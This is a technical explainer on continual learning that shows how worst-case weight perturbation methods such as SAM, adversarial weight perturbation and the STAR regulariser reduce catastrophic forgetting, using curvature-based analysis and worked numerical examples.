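# Worst-case weight perturbation as a regulariser against forgetting in continual learning

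## How later training makes a network forget, and why curvature matters

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, or on a stream of data whose distribution changes over time, with little or no access to the earlier data. When a neural network trains on a second task, its performance on the first usually drops quickly and sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Worst-case weight perturbation is a family of methods for reducing this. At each training step, it searches for the small change to the network's weights that would do the most damage, then adjusts the weights so that even this change would do little. If the search works, later training can move the weights some distance without wiping out what the network learned before.

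A network uses the same weights for every task, so some forgetting is expected: training on a new task moves the weights towards values that suit it, which are probably not the values that suited the old one. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues expected mild losses, guessing that many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 instead found drastic losses, even after a little training on new data. Lack of capacity isn't the cause, since the same network can learn both tasks if their training examples are interleaved. In industry the usual solution is to retrain from scratch on old and new data together, which requires a full training run each time.

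### The setting and its scores

Most experiments take an existing image collection and cut its classes into tasks. CIFAR-100, for example, holds small photographs in 100 classes, which researchers split into ten tasks of ten classes or twenty tasks of five. What the network has to do at test time then matters a great deal. In task-incremental learning it receives the identity of the task along with the image, and only has to choose among that task's classes. In class-incremental learning it has to choose among all the classes so far. A network that has learned cats and dogs, and later cows and horses, must tell a cat from a cow in the second setting but never in the first. (There is also domain-incremental learning, where the labels stay the same and the conditions change, as in learning to drive in different weather.)

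*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) reports results on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. In the task-incremental setting, a network trained on the tasks in order, with no protection against forgetting, finished at 61.4% average accuracy, against 78.8% for a network trained on all the tasks at once. In the class-incremental setting, the figures were 7.7% and 49.8%. A network that only answers with one of the last ten classes cannot score above 10%, so 7.7% is about what we would expect if the network had completely forgotten the first nine tasks.

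The simplest protection against forgetting is rehearsal. The training procedure keeps a small store of past examples, called the rehearsal buffer, and at each step adds the loss on a batch from the buffer to the loss on the new batch. Many methods fill the buffer by reservoir sampling, which gives every example in the stream so far the same chance of a place. *STAR* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the best-known use of worst-case perturbation in continual learning, reports class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes split into five tasks. Training on the tasks in order without a buffer reached 19.67%, and training on all the data at once reached 92.38%. Plain rehearsal reached 44.79% with a buffer of 200 images and 57.74% with 500, which is 1% of the training set. A small buffer therefore recovers much of the lost accuracy, but even with 500 images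 rehearsal remains more than thirty points below training on all the data at once.

Class-incremental learning seems to need a buffer or something like it. Van de Ven and colleagues found that methods that only keep the weights or the predictions steady do badly in this setting, while rehearsal holds up. They hypothesise that this is because a network that learns to tell the digit 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, is never trained to tell 1 from 2, and keeping its old behaviour perfectly intact would not teach it to.

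Two scores recur in almost every experiment. Write a(k, j) for the test accuracy on task j after the network has trained on tasks 1 to k. Average accuracy after k tasks is

A(k) = (1/k) Σ a(k, j), summing over j = 1, …, k.

Average accuracy alone can mislead. A network that keeps the first task perfectly and learns nothing of the second scores 50%, and so does a network that learns the second perfectly and loses the first. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore proposed a separate measure of forgetting. For each earlier task j, take the best accuracy the network had on it at any earlier stage and subtract the accuracy it has now:

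f(j) = max a(l, j) − a(k, j), with the maximum over l = 1, …, k−1.

Final forgetting is the average of f(j) over the k−1 earlier tasks, computed after the last task. In their example, accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of four tasks. Forgetting is the drop from the best earlier accuracy, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Comparing only the first and last accuracies would give 0.2 and miss the improvement from training on the second task. They also defined intransigence, the shortfall on a new task relative to a reference network trained on all the data, because a network that changes very little can score well on forgetting.

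Continual learning involves a trade-off between stability, which is keeping what the network has learned, and plasticity, which is the ability to learn something new. Methods that improve one tend to hurt the other.

In class-incremental learning, the forgetting score also reflects the growing number of classes. With ten tasks of ten classes each, the network chooses among ten classes after the first task and a hundred after the last, so its accuracy on the first ten would fall even if it had forgotten nothing. For this reason, the survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) uses average accuracy as its main score. *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021) raises the same concern and redefines the scores over the growing set of classes.

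### The quadratic approximation

Accuracy is hard to analyse mathematically because it changes only in jumps, when a prediction flips, whereas the loss is smoother. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) defines the forgetting of a first task as the rise in its loss, L₁(θ₂) − L₁(θ₁), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights at the end of the first and second tasks. Most later work on flatness and forgetting builds on the paper's argument.

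Let Δ = θ₂ − θ₁ be the move that the second task causes. Expand the old loss around θ₁ to second order:

L₁(θ₁ + Δ) ≈ L₁(θ₁) + ∇L₁(θ₁)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss at θ₁. If training on the first task ran until it settled, the gradient there is close to zero and the middle term drops out:

forgetting ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ.

The eigenvectors of H are directions in the space of weights, and the eigenvalue λᵢ that goes with each is the curvature along it, meaning how strongly the loss bends upwards when the weights move that way. At a minimum none of them is negative. If Δᵢ is the part of the move that lies along direction i, the formula becomes ½(λ₁Δ₁² + λ₂Δ₂² + …). Putting the largest eigenvalue in place of all the others can only increase the sum, so

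½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½λmax‖Δ‖².

A move of length 0.1 along a direction of curvature 100 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same move along a direction of curvature 1 raises it by 0.005, a hundred times less. A move of that length with equal components in both directions raises the loss by about 0.25, nearly all of it from the high-curvature direction.

The bound is exact only when the whole move lies along the sharpest direction. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this unlikely in a large network. They treated the move as random relative to the eigenvectors of the old Hessian, and a random vector in a high-dimensional space is usually nearly orthogonal to any given direction. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, with one direction of curvature 100 and 999 of curvature 1. A random move of length 0.1 then raises the old task's loss by about 0.0055 on average, roughly a ninetieth of the increase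 from the worst move of the same length. On that view, the average of all the eigenvalues should predict forgetting better than the largest. They kept λmax anyway, partly because it is convenient and partly because the training choices they studied lower the whole spectrum together.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that a second-order expansion of a neural network's loss can be arbitrarily bad when the change in weights is not small. They defend using it because the loss of a network with far more weights than it needs tends to be almost convex in a reasonable neighbourhood of a minimum. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, did find that the estimate follows the rise in loss on the old task early in training on the new one.

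The approximation is still in use. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models, with the pretraining loss as the old loss and Δ as the change in weights from fine-tuning. They write forgetting as ½‖Δ‖²κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖² is the curvature in the direction the weights move. This form is probably the most useful because it separates how far the weights move from how sharply the old loss curves in that direction.

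### Moving less, or making the surroundings flatter

The formula offers two ways to forget less: shorten Δ, or lower the curvature that Δ meets.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network trains on task B, EWC adds a penalty (c/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)² to the loss. Here θ* holds the weights after task A, c sets the penalty's strength, and Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix, which near a minimum approximates the curvature along weight i. The penalty therefore holds a weight more firmly the more task A depends on it. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalised changes to all weights equally, the network retained much of task A but could not learn task B properly.

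How well EWC works depends heavily on the setting. In the ten-task CIFAR-100 comparison, it reached 76.3% accuracy when the network was given the task identity, close to the 78.8% of joint training. In the class-incremental version, it reached 8.2%, barely above training with no protection against forgetting.

The second way works on the old task's solution before the new task arrives. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried it with ordinary training choices and no new algorithm. Their "stable" regime used dropout (switching off random units during training), a large initial learning rate that decays, and small batches, all of which tend to lead to flatter minima. Their "plastic" regime used none of these. On Permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in its own fixed way, they trained two tasks in all four combinations:

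| First task | Second task | Forgetting of the first task |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.61 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 |

The training regime of the first task matters most, as one would expect if the shape of the old minimum determines how much the first task's loss rises when the weights later move. The second task's regime also matters, probably because it affects how far the weights move. Flat solutions in these experiments tended to have smaller weights, which puts them closer together, so the network travels less between them. The experiments don't separate the effects of curvature and distance, and dropout and the other regime choices may also reduce forgetting in ways unrelated to curvature.

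A high learning rate tends to bring the network to a flatter region, but it also means larger steps away from the old solution once the next task begins. Mirzadeh and colleagues compromised by starting with a high rate on the first task and lowering it a little for each later one. Over twenty tasks made from CIFAR-100, their stable regime ended at 59.9% average accuracy with forgetting of 0.08, compared with 40.4% and 0.31 for plain training and 42.7% and 0.28 for EWC. Training on all the tasks together gave 64.8%. This is a strong result for a method with no buffer and no extra loss term, though accuracy on the current task drops slightly.

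Flatness may ease the stability-plasticity trade-off, whereas restricting weight changes only selects a balance between the two. In *CPR*, Cha, Hsu and colleagues (2020) describe each task as having a region of weights where its error is low. If these regions are narrow, their overlap shrinks to almost nothing after a few tasks, and the network has to give up either the old tasks or the new one. Wide regions overlap more, leaving more weights that suit all the tasks. To test this, they added a term to EWC that discourages overconfident predictions, which is known to widen minima. As they strengthened the term on CIFAR-100, intransigence fell steadily, and forgetting also fell, though less regularly. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that networks starting from pretrained weights forget less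 than those starting from random ones because they settle in wider minima, where the same later change in weights raises the old loss by less.

### The move is unknown in advance

The network has to reach a flat region while it is training on the current task, because most of that task's data is gone afterwards. But the increase in that task's loss, approximately ½ΔᵀHΔ, depends on the weight change Δ, which later tasks determine. Eskandar and colleagues measure forgetting by comparing the current network with the network some steps later, and they point out that this can't be computed during training because the later weights do not exist yet. For language models, Watts and colleagues add that even someone who knew the later task would not know in which direction fine-tuning will move the final checkpoint, and that low curvature guarantees nothing beyond the radius where the quadratic approximation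 holds.

One could instead restrict the later updates to directions where the old loss is flat. *PLATE* (2026) does this, and its bound replaces λmax with the largest curvature inside the permitted set of updates. But computing this curvature is generally intractable, and estimating it reliably without the old data is hard.

Otherwise a method has to substitute something for Δ. It can guess a likely direction, which protects well if the guess is good and perhaps not at all if it isn't. It can average over many random moves of length r, which amounts to lowering the average curvature, since the expected increase in loss is ½r² times the mean eigenvalue of H. Or it can use the worst move of length r, which increases the loss by ½r²λmax.

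In the example with 1,000 weights, the last two differ by a factor of about ninety, so the choice between them matters. The right choice depends on how later training actually moves the weights. If these moves behaved like random vectors, as Mirzadeh and colleagues assumed, preparing for the worst case would mostly waste effort. Peng and colleagues found that updates from a new task are biased towards the old task's sharpest directions, and that random moves of the same size cause almost no forgetting. This favours preparing for the worst case, which also requires no knowledge of the later tasks, only a radius and a way to search within it.

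## Worst-case weight perturbation before continual learning: adversarial weight perturbation and SAM

In 2020, three groups proposed training a network against the worst small change to its weights. They wanted networks to do better on new data of the same kind as the training data, not to reduce forgetting. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, added the method to the training of networks that have to withstand manipulated inputs. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, applied it to ordinary training and called it sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the name by which it became widely known. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2020), in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation*, independently reached almost the same algorithm. The methods for continual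 learning inherit this objective and the shortcuts that make it practical to compute.

### The objective and its one-step solution

Write L(θ) for the training loss at weights θ. Ordinary training lowers L(θ) itself. Worst-case training lowers the highest loss anywhere in a ball around θ:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) ].

The perturbation ball is the set of allowed changes δ. The inner maximisation searches the ball for the δ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts θ to reduce this worst-case loss. The worst-case loss equals L(θ) plus the largest possible rise in loss within the ball, which Foret and colleagues use as their measure of sharpness. A point with low loss but steep surroundings therefore has a high worst-case loss.

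Finding the exact maximum is far too expensive for a large network. SAM instead replaces the loss near θ by its first-order expansion, L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + δᵀg, where g is the gradient ∇L(θ). Only δᵀg depends on δ. For a δ of fixed length this product is largest when δ points the same way as g, and it grows with the length of δ, so the best choice lies on the boundary of the ball:

δ = ρg/‖g‖.

The predicted rise in loss is ρ‖g‖. One training step then runs as follows:

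1. Compute the gradient g at θ on a batch of training data.
2. Move the weights to θ + ρg/‖g‖ (the ascent step) and compute the gradient g′ there, on the same batch.
3. Return to θ and take an ordinary training step with g′ in place of g, so that θ becomes θ − ηg′, where η is the learning rate.

This takes two gradient evaluations per step where ordinary training takes one.

Step 3 ignores the fact that δ itself depends on θ. By the chain rule, the full gradient of L(θ + δ) is g′ plus the term

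(ρ/‖g‖) H (I − ggᵀ/‖g‖²) g′,

where H is the Hessian at θ, and SAM drops this term. The bracket removes the part of g′ that lies along g, so the term is zero whenever the gradient keeps its direction between θ and the ascent point. It would also be unnecessary if δ were the exact and only maximiser, by a standard result in optimisation (Danskin's theorem). What SAM drops is therefore a correction that arises only because the inner search is approximate.

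Foret and colleagues dropped the term to save time, then tested the effect of leaving it out. On CIFAR-10, the updates with and without it pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training, then differed more as the network neared convergence. The network trained without the term had a lower final test error, which they could not explain.

### One step worked by hand

Take a loss with one sharp and one flat direction, L = ½(100a² + b²), at the point (a, b) = (0.1, 1), with ρ = 0.05. The loss there is 1. The gradient is (100a, b) = (10, 1), with length about 10.05, so

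δ = 0.05 × (10, 1)/10.05 ≈ (0.0498, 0.0050).

At the ascent point (0.1498, 1.0050), the gradient is about (14.98, 1.005), an increase of half along a and half a per cent along b. With a learning rate of 0.001, an ordinary step takes a from 0.1 to 0.090, while a SAM step takes it to 0.085. Both leave b at about 0.999. On any quadratic loss, g′ equals g + ρHg/‖g‖. Multiplying by H scales each component of the gradient by its own curvature, so almost all of the increase is along the sharp direction. The dropped term is negligible here, at about (0.024, −0.002).

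The one-step search also comes close to the worst case in this example, reaching a loss of 1.6263 compared with the true maximum of 1.6267 within the ball.

SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another. Chen and Zhou (2026) point out in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that a gradient from a distant point would carry almost no information about the loss around θ. They explain that g′, when applied at θ, points more directly towards the highest nearby loss than g does, so stepping against it leads more directly away from that loss. In the example, g points at 5.7° from the a-axis and g′ at 3.84°, while the true worst point in the ball lies at 3.83°.

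Chen and Zhou plotted the loss around a real network during training and found that g′ was usually a better guide than g, but often a rough one, and that its quality varied a lot as training went on. Taking more ascent steps doesn't necessarily help. After several steps, the search path may have curved far from its starting direction, and the gradient at its end, applied back at θ, can point towards a fairly flat region.

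This fits what Foret and colleagues found when they varied the number of ascent steps. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the measured sharpness was 0.17 with a one-step search and 2.26 with a five-step search, so a single step missed most of the possible rise in loss. Yet the test error was 2.77% in both cases. On CIFAR-100, extra steps lowered it only from 16.72% to about 16.6%. Better inner maximisation apparently helps very little, at least for accuracy on new data.

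### Why a quadratic cannot show a preference for flat regions

The worked example shows how SAM reacts to sharp directions. It can't show SAM finding a flatter solution, because a pure quadratic has the same Hessian at every point. The worst-case loss and the ordinary loss both have their minimum at the origin.

SAM doesn't settle at that minimum, because its ascent step always has length ρ, however small the gradient, so g′ never shrinks to zero. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that on a quadratic, for almost every starting point and a small enough learning rate, the weights eventually jump back and forth across the minimum along the sharpest direction, at a distance of ηρλmax/(2 − ηλmax) from it. In the example, this distance is about 0.0026 along the a-axis.

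Worst-case training favours flatter minima when the curvature varies. Suppose L = ½k(c)a², a valley whose floor is the line a = 0. The loss is zero all along the floor, so ordinary gradient descent stops wherever it reaches it. The worst loss within a small ball of radius ρ around a point on the floor is about ½ρ²k(c). With ρ = 0.05, this is 0.125 where the curvature k is 100, and 0.00125 where it is 1. Moving along the valley towards smaller k therefore reduces the worst-case loss. The jumping lets SAM do this, because each ascent step lands about ρ up the valley wall, where the gradient has a component of roughly ½ρ²k′(c) along the floor.

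This pull is weak, since ρ² is only 1/400 here. Wen and colleagues therefore analyse SAM in two phases. SAM first descends to the valley much as ordinary gradient descent would, then drifts along it for on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, usually invisible to people, that makes a network misclassify it. The standard defence is adversarial training, which at each step searches for the most damaging small change to each training image, then trains on the altered images.

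Adversarial training overfits badly. Wu and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (full passes through the data), after which it correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy was always below ten points. They then measured how fast the loss on attacked images rose as they moved the weights in random directions. The loss surface around the weights stayed flat until about epoch 100, when test performance peaked, and became steadily sharper as the gap grew. Several known improvements to adversarial training also made the loss surface flatter, though they weren't designed to.

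A correlation like this doesn't establish that sharpness causes the gap, but it suggested penalising sharpness directly. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) therefore adds a second maximisation, over the weights:

min over θ of [ max over δ of (1/n) Σ max over x′ᵢ of ℓ(θ + δ; x′ᵢ, yᵢ) ].

Here x′ᵢ is an altered version of image i within a small distance of the original, yᵢ is its label, ℓ is the loss on one image and n is the number of images. Each image gets its own worst alteration, whereas a single δ is chosen to raise the loss most across the whole batch. Wu and colleagues combine the two because they see the input changes as a local worst case and the weight change as a global one. By default, AWP takes ten ascent steps on the images and then one on the weights. This adds only about 8% to the training time, because the search over images already takes most of that time.

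AWP limits the weight change in each layer l to ‖δₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖, so layers with larger weights may change more. Wu and colleagues found that γ between 0.001 and 0.005 worked well. At γ = 0.02 the loss around the weights was flattest, but the network fitted its training data less well and test performance fell.

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised accuracy on attacked test images from 52.79% to 55.39% at each method's best point in training, and from 44.44% to 54.73% after the last epoch. Most of the benefit therefore comes from preventing a drop in accuracy late in training. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reaches the same conclusion, and also finds that large weight perturbations lower the best robustness. It attributes this to the network giving up some capacity to defend against them, which may matter in continual learning too, where the network needs capacity for later tasks.

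Wu and colleagues also compared worst-case with random weight changes. A random change had to be as large as the weights (γ = 1) to flatten the surrounding loss landscape as much as AWP did at γ = 0.005, and at that size the network no longer trained well. Random changes small enough to train with, up to γ = 0.3, brought almost no improvement. This is what one would expect if most of the increase in loss comes from a few sharp directions.

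### SAM and adversarial model perturbation

Foret and colleagues started from a theorem that bounds the loss on new data. Under some technical conditions, and with high probability over the choice of training set, this loss is at most the highest training loss within the ball plus a term that grows with ‖θ‖²/ρ². They replaced that term with an ordinary penalty on large weights to get the SAM objective.

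The theorem gives weaker support for a worst-case search than it seems to. Its proof first bounds the loss on new data by the average training loss under random weight changes, then replaces this average with the maximum, which is larger. Wen and colleagues observe that, taken at face value, the theory supports minimising the average. But when Foret and colleagues tried random changes of the same length on CIFAR-10, the network was less accurate than with SAM.

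SAM consistently improved ordinary image classification. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet (a common image classifier) had a test error of 16.5% with SAM and 18.8% without. On the much larger ImageNet, SAM reduced the error of a 152-layer network from 20.3% to 18.4%. Foret and colleagues trained the networks without SAM for up to twice as many epochs, to make up for SAM's second gradient evaluation. SAM adds one setting, ρ, for which 0.05 was a sound default.

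Foret and colleagues also found that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. In the quadratic estimate of forgetting, ½λmax‖Δ‖², this would reduce the bound for a given later weight change Δ by a factor of about 24. This probably explains why SAM looked promising to people working on forgetting, although Foret and colleagues trained on a single task and did not measure any later change.

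Zheng and colleagues' adversarial model perturbation (AMP) has the same objective. The main difference is in the inner search. AMP takes a chosen number of ascent steps, each proportional to the gradient, and pulls δ back to the boundary only if it leaves the ball, whereas SAM takes a single step that always reaches the boundary. AMP's δ can therefore stay well inside the ball where the gradient is small.

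AMP also came with a clear account of when worst-case training would choose a flatter solution over a deeper one. Zheng and colleagues modelled each minimum as an upside-down bell curve with depth A and, along its narrowest direction, width σ. If the loss far from the minimum is C, the lowest worst-case loss it can offer is

C − A exp(−ρ²/2σ²).

With ρ = 0.05, a minimum of depth 1 and width 0.05 has a worst-case loss of C − 0.61, while one of depth 0.9 and width 0.2 has a worst-case loss of C − 0.87. Ordinary training favours the first because it is deeper, but AMP favours the second because its worst-case loss is lower. Of a minimum's widths in different directions, only the narrowest enters the formula.

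### The shape of the ball

Foret and colleagues compared two ways of limiting the size of the perturbation. The usual one bounds its Euclidean length by ρ. The other bounds the change in each weight separately, so every weight moves by the full ρ in the direction of its gradient's sign. The Euclidean bound gave better accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Both of these choices measure the change in absolute terms, which makes sharpness depend on how the weights are scaled. In a network with ReLU units (which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones), multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same but can change the sharpness a great deal. In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues used such rescalings to argue that sharp minima can generalise well, since rescaling can make a good network look arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions.

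Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing the function it computes. Consider a network with two positive weights, u and v, whose output is uv for an input of 1 and whose loss is ½(uv − 1)². At (1, 1) the loss is zero and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is u² + v² = 2. At (10, 0.1) the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalue is 100.01. The highest loss within a ball of radius ρ = 0.05 is about 0.0026 around the first point and about 0.125 around the second. Full-size networks behave the same way. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured a largest eigenvalue of 1990 for an adversarially trained network. It fell to 505 when they doubled the weights and rose to 7936 when they halved them, while robustness to attacks stayed the same.

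AWP's layer-relative ball avoids the difficulty. Wu and colleagues chose it partly because of this rescaling and partly because typical weight sizes differ so much between layers that no single radius suits them all. In the small example, if each weight may change by at most 1% of its size, the product uv can rise from 1 to at most 1.01² = 1.0201, both at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1).

Kwon and colleagues proposed a finer version in 2021, adaptive SAM (ASAM), which scales the ball weight by weight. It requires Σ(δᵢ/θᵢ)² ≤ ρ², so large weights may move far and small ones only a little. The same first-order argument as before gives the solution

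δᵢ = ρθᵢ²gᵢ / √(Σ(θⱼgⱼ)²).

Scaling a weight up now enlarges its allowance in proportion, so a rescaling that preserves the function also preserves the measured sharpness.

The rescaling objection is probably less damaging for forgetting than for generalisation. The networks at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make identical predictions, but further training affects them differently. For a given error in the output, a gradient step with learning rate η changes the product uv in proportion to η(u² + v²), which is about fifty times larger at (10, 0.1). If later tasks use ordinary gradient steps at a fixed learning rate, the second network is more fragile, and an absolute ball accounts for this difference but a relative ball doesn't. In real training, the optimiser and the normalisation layers also affect how far each weight moves, so neither kind of ball is clearly right.

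### Worst-case and average-case flatness

Near a minimum, flatness in the worst direction depends on the largest eigenvalue of H, while flatness averaged over random directions depends on the trace of H, the sum of its eigenvalues. Stutz and colleagues measured both kinds in networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. Robustness on new images correlated with both, but more strongly with average flatness. In plots of the loss, a network trained with AWP looked flat along random directions but particularly sharp along adversarial ones, although the researchers caution that judging flatness from such plots is unreliable.

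SAM sets out to reduce the worst case, but what the algorithm does depends on its approximations. Wen and colleagues compared three versions of the perturbed loss and worked out which minimum each favours when ρ is small and the optimiser minimises that loss exactly:

| Where the loss is evaluated | What exact minimisation favours |
|---|---|
| At the worst point in the ball | A small largest eigenvalue |
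| One ascent step along the gradient | A small smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| At a random point, averaged | A small trace |

The middle row is surprising because SAM is supposed to minimise the one-step loss. Just off the floor of a valley, on its gentlest side, the gradient points up the gentlest slope, so a one-step search finds hardly any rise even if the loss rises steeply in another direction. Minimising the one-step loss exactly would lead to such points.

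SAM avoids this because it drops the extra term from its gradient. Its updates then turn the gradient towards the sharpest direction, as in the quadratic example, and Wen and colleagues proved that SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue when each step uses the whole training set. The two approximations are misleading separately but together roughly achieve SAM's aim. This may also explain why restoring the term made results worse in the experiment by Foret and colleagues, although that experiment used small batches.

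Wen and colleagues proved that SAM with a batch size of one lowers the trace instead. For a network with a single output that fits its data perfectly, the loss on one example curves in only one direction, so the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian equals the trace. Penalising the largest eigenvalue for each example in turn therefore penalises, on average, the trace for the whole training set. The proofs assume a very small learning rate and an even smaller ρ, and they do not cover batch sizes between one and the full training set.

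Later work has filled in part of that gap. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, studied SAM with a separate perturbation for each small group of m examples within a batch. Foret and colleagues had already found that smaller m gives better accuracy on new data, and perturbations computed on the full training set give little or no gain over ordinary training. For a simplified SAM without the division by ‖g‖, Luo and colleagues showed that the algorithm behaves as if the loss contained the penalty

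(ρ/2m) tr V,

where V measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ. Splitting a batch of 128 into groups of 16 therefore makes the penalty eight times stronger. Near a minimum V is approximately the Hessian, so the penalty acts on the trace. For SAM itself the pattern is similar, though without so neat a formula.

The full-batch result also needs qualifying, because it relies on the gradient aligning with the sharpest direction. In *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025) found that this alignment was poor throughout the training of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, and that SAM did not reduce the largest eigenvalue efficiently. They also tested a reversed SAM, which steps down the gradient before measuring it. Near a minimum, this should work about as well as SAM, because the quadratic term is the same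 in both directions. It reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.5% for SAM and 94.8% for training with neither. The theorem still holds, but most of SAM's practical benefit seems to arise away from minima. Adding an estimate of the sharpest direction to SAM's perturbation raised accuracy to 95.9%.

The theory of SAM was still developing in 2026. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) bounds the largest eigenvalue at any minimum where SAM can stably remain. The bound depends jointly on batch size, learning rate, ρ and a limit on gradient size. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) drops the usual assumption that ρ is small. It finds that, in a simple family of linear networks, SAM and ordinary gradient descent tend towards the same solution in the long run but can emphasise different features along the way.

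How much SAM reduces forgetting depends on which eigenvalues it lowers. In the earlier example of a network with 1,000 weights, one direction has curvature 100 and the other 999 have curvature 1. Halving all the small curvatures cuts the trace by about 45%, yet a later move along the sharp direction does as much harm as before. The largest eigenvalue can't exceed the trace at a minimum of the loss, but here that gives a limit of 1,099 on an eigenvalue of 100. If later tasks push the weights towards the old task's sharpest directions, as Peng and colleagues found, then small-batch SAM mainly reduces the trace, which is only indirectly related to the damage.

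## From forgetting to a worst-case prediction loss: the STAR regulariser

SAM and AWP lower the highest training loss near the current weights, whatever data that loss covers. Eskandar and colleagues wanted an objective aimed at forgetting, so they started from a definition of forgetting and replaced, one at a time, the parts that a training procedure cannot compute. The result, STAR (stability-inducing parameter-space regularisation), is an extra loss term for any method with a rehearsal buffer. It is low when even the worst small change to the weights barely alters the network's predictions on buffered examples.

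### From a difference in errors to a loss

Write f(x; θ) for the class that a network with weights θ assigns to an input x, and q(x; θ) for its output probabilities. The indicator 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If θₜ are the weights now and θₜ₊ₛ the weights s steps later, then

Forgetting(t, s) = E( 1[f(x; θₜ₊ₛ) ≠ y] − 1[f(x; θₜ) ≠ y] ).

The average E runs over all the data that has arrived up to time t, and each earlier distribution counts equally. The forgetting measure is the later error rate minus the present one. It compares any two moments in training, whereas Chaudhry and colleagues' forgetting score compares accuracies at the ends of tasks.

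If the network gets an example right both times, or wrong both times, the two indicators cancel. An example that is right now and wrong later contributes +1, and one that is wrong now and right later contributes −1. So

Forgetting = share of examples forgotten − share of examples newly learned.

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 old images correctly. Later it gets 150 of those wrong, but also gets 60 of its earlier mistakes right. Forgetting is then 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09, and it would be negative if the gains outnumbered the losses. STAR targets only the 150 losses. Because gains can only reduce forgetting, it can never exceed the share of images lost, so keeping that share small is enough. However, the regulariser does not reward learning anything new, which depends entirely on the ordinary training loss.

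Like accuracy, the share of forgotten examples changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Eskandar and colleagues therefore replace it with the KL divergence between the present and the later output probabilities, counted only on examples that the network classifies correctly now. For weights θ and θ′ the divergence on one input is

KL(q(x; θ), q(x; θ′)) = Σ q(x; θ)ₖ log( q(x; θ)ₖ / q(x; θ′)ₖ ), summing over the classes k.

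It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

KL divergence is a loose substitute for forgetting. For example, a network might have to classify an image of a cat as either cat or dog. If the probability of cat falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the KL divergence is about 0.23, yet the network still answers correctly. If it falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the divergence is only about 0.02, but the network has forgotten the image. A low KL divergence rules out forgetting only when the network was initially confident. However, the divergence rises as the probability of the correct class falls, even before the prediction flips, which is useful if the fall is likely to continue.

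The average over all past data is the next obstacle, since most of that data is gone. STAR uses the buffer in its place. Let M* be the buffered examples that the network currently classifies correctly. The loss becomes

L_FG(θₜ, θₜ₊ₛ) = Σ KL(q(x; θₜ), q(x; θₜ₊ₛ)), summing over the examples in M*.

A few hundred buffered images may not represent all the earlier data well. On CIFAR-10, a buffer of 200 images stands in for 40,000 earlier ones by the time the fifth task begins. The network also trains on the buffered images repeatedly, so its predictions on them are probably more accurate and stable than its predictions on old images it no longer sees. STAR can then measure little sensitivity to weight changes on the buffer while predictions on the rest of the old data are more sensitive.

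That leaves the future weights. Eskandar and colleagues replace θₜ₊ₛ with the worst point in a perturbation ball around the present weights:

L_STAR(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ d of L_FG(θ, θ + δ).

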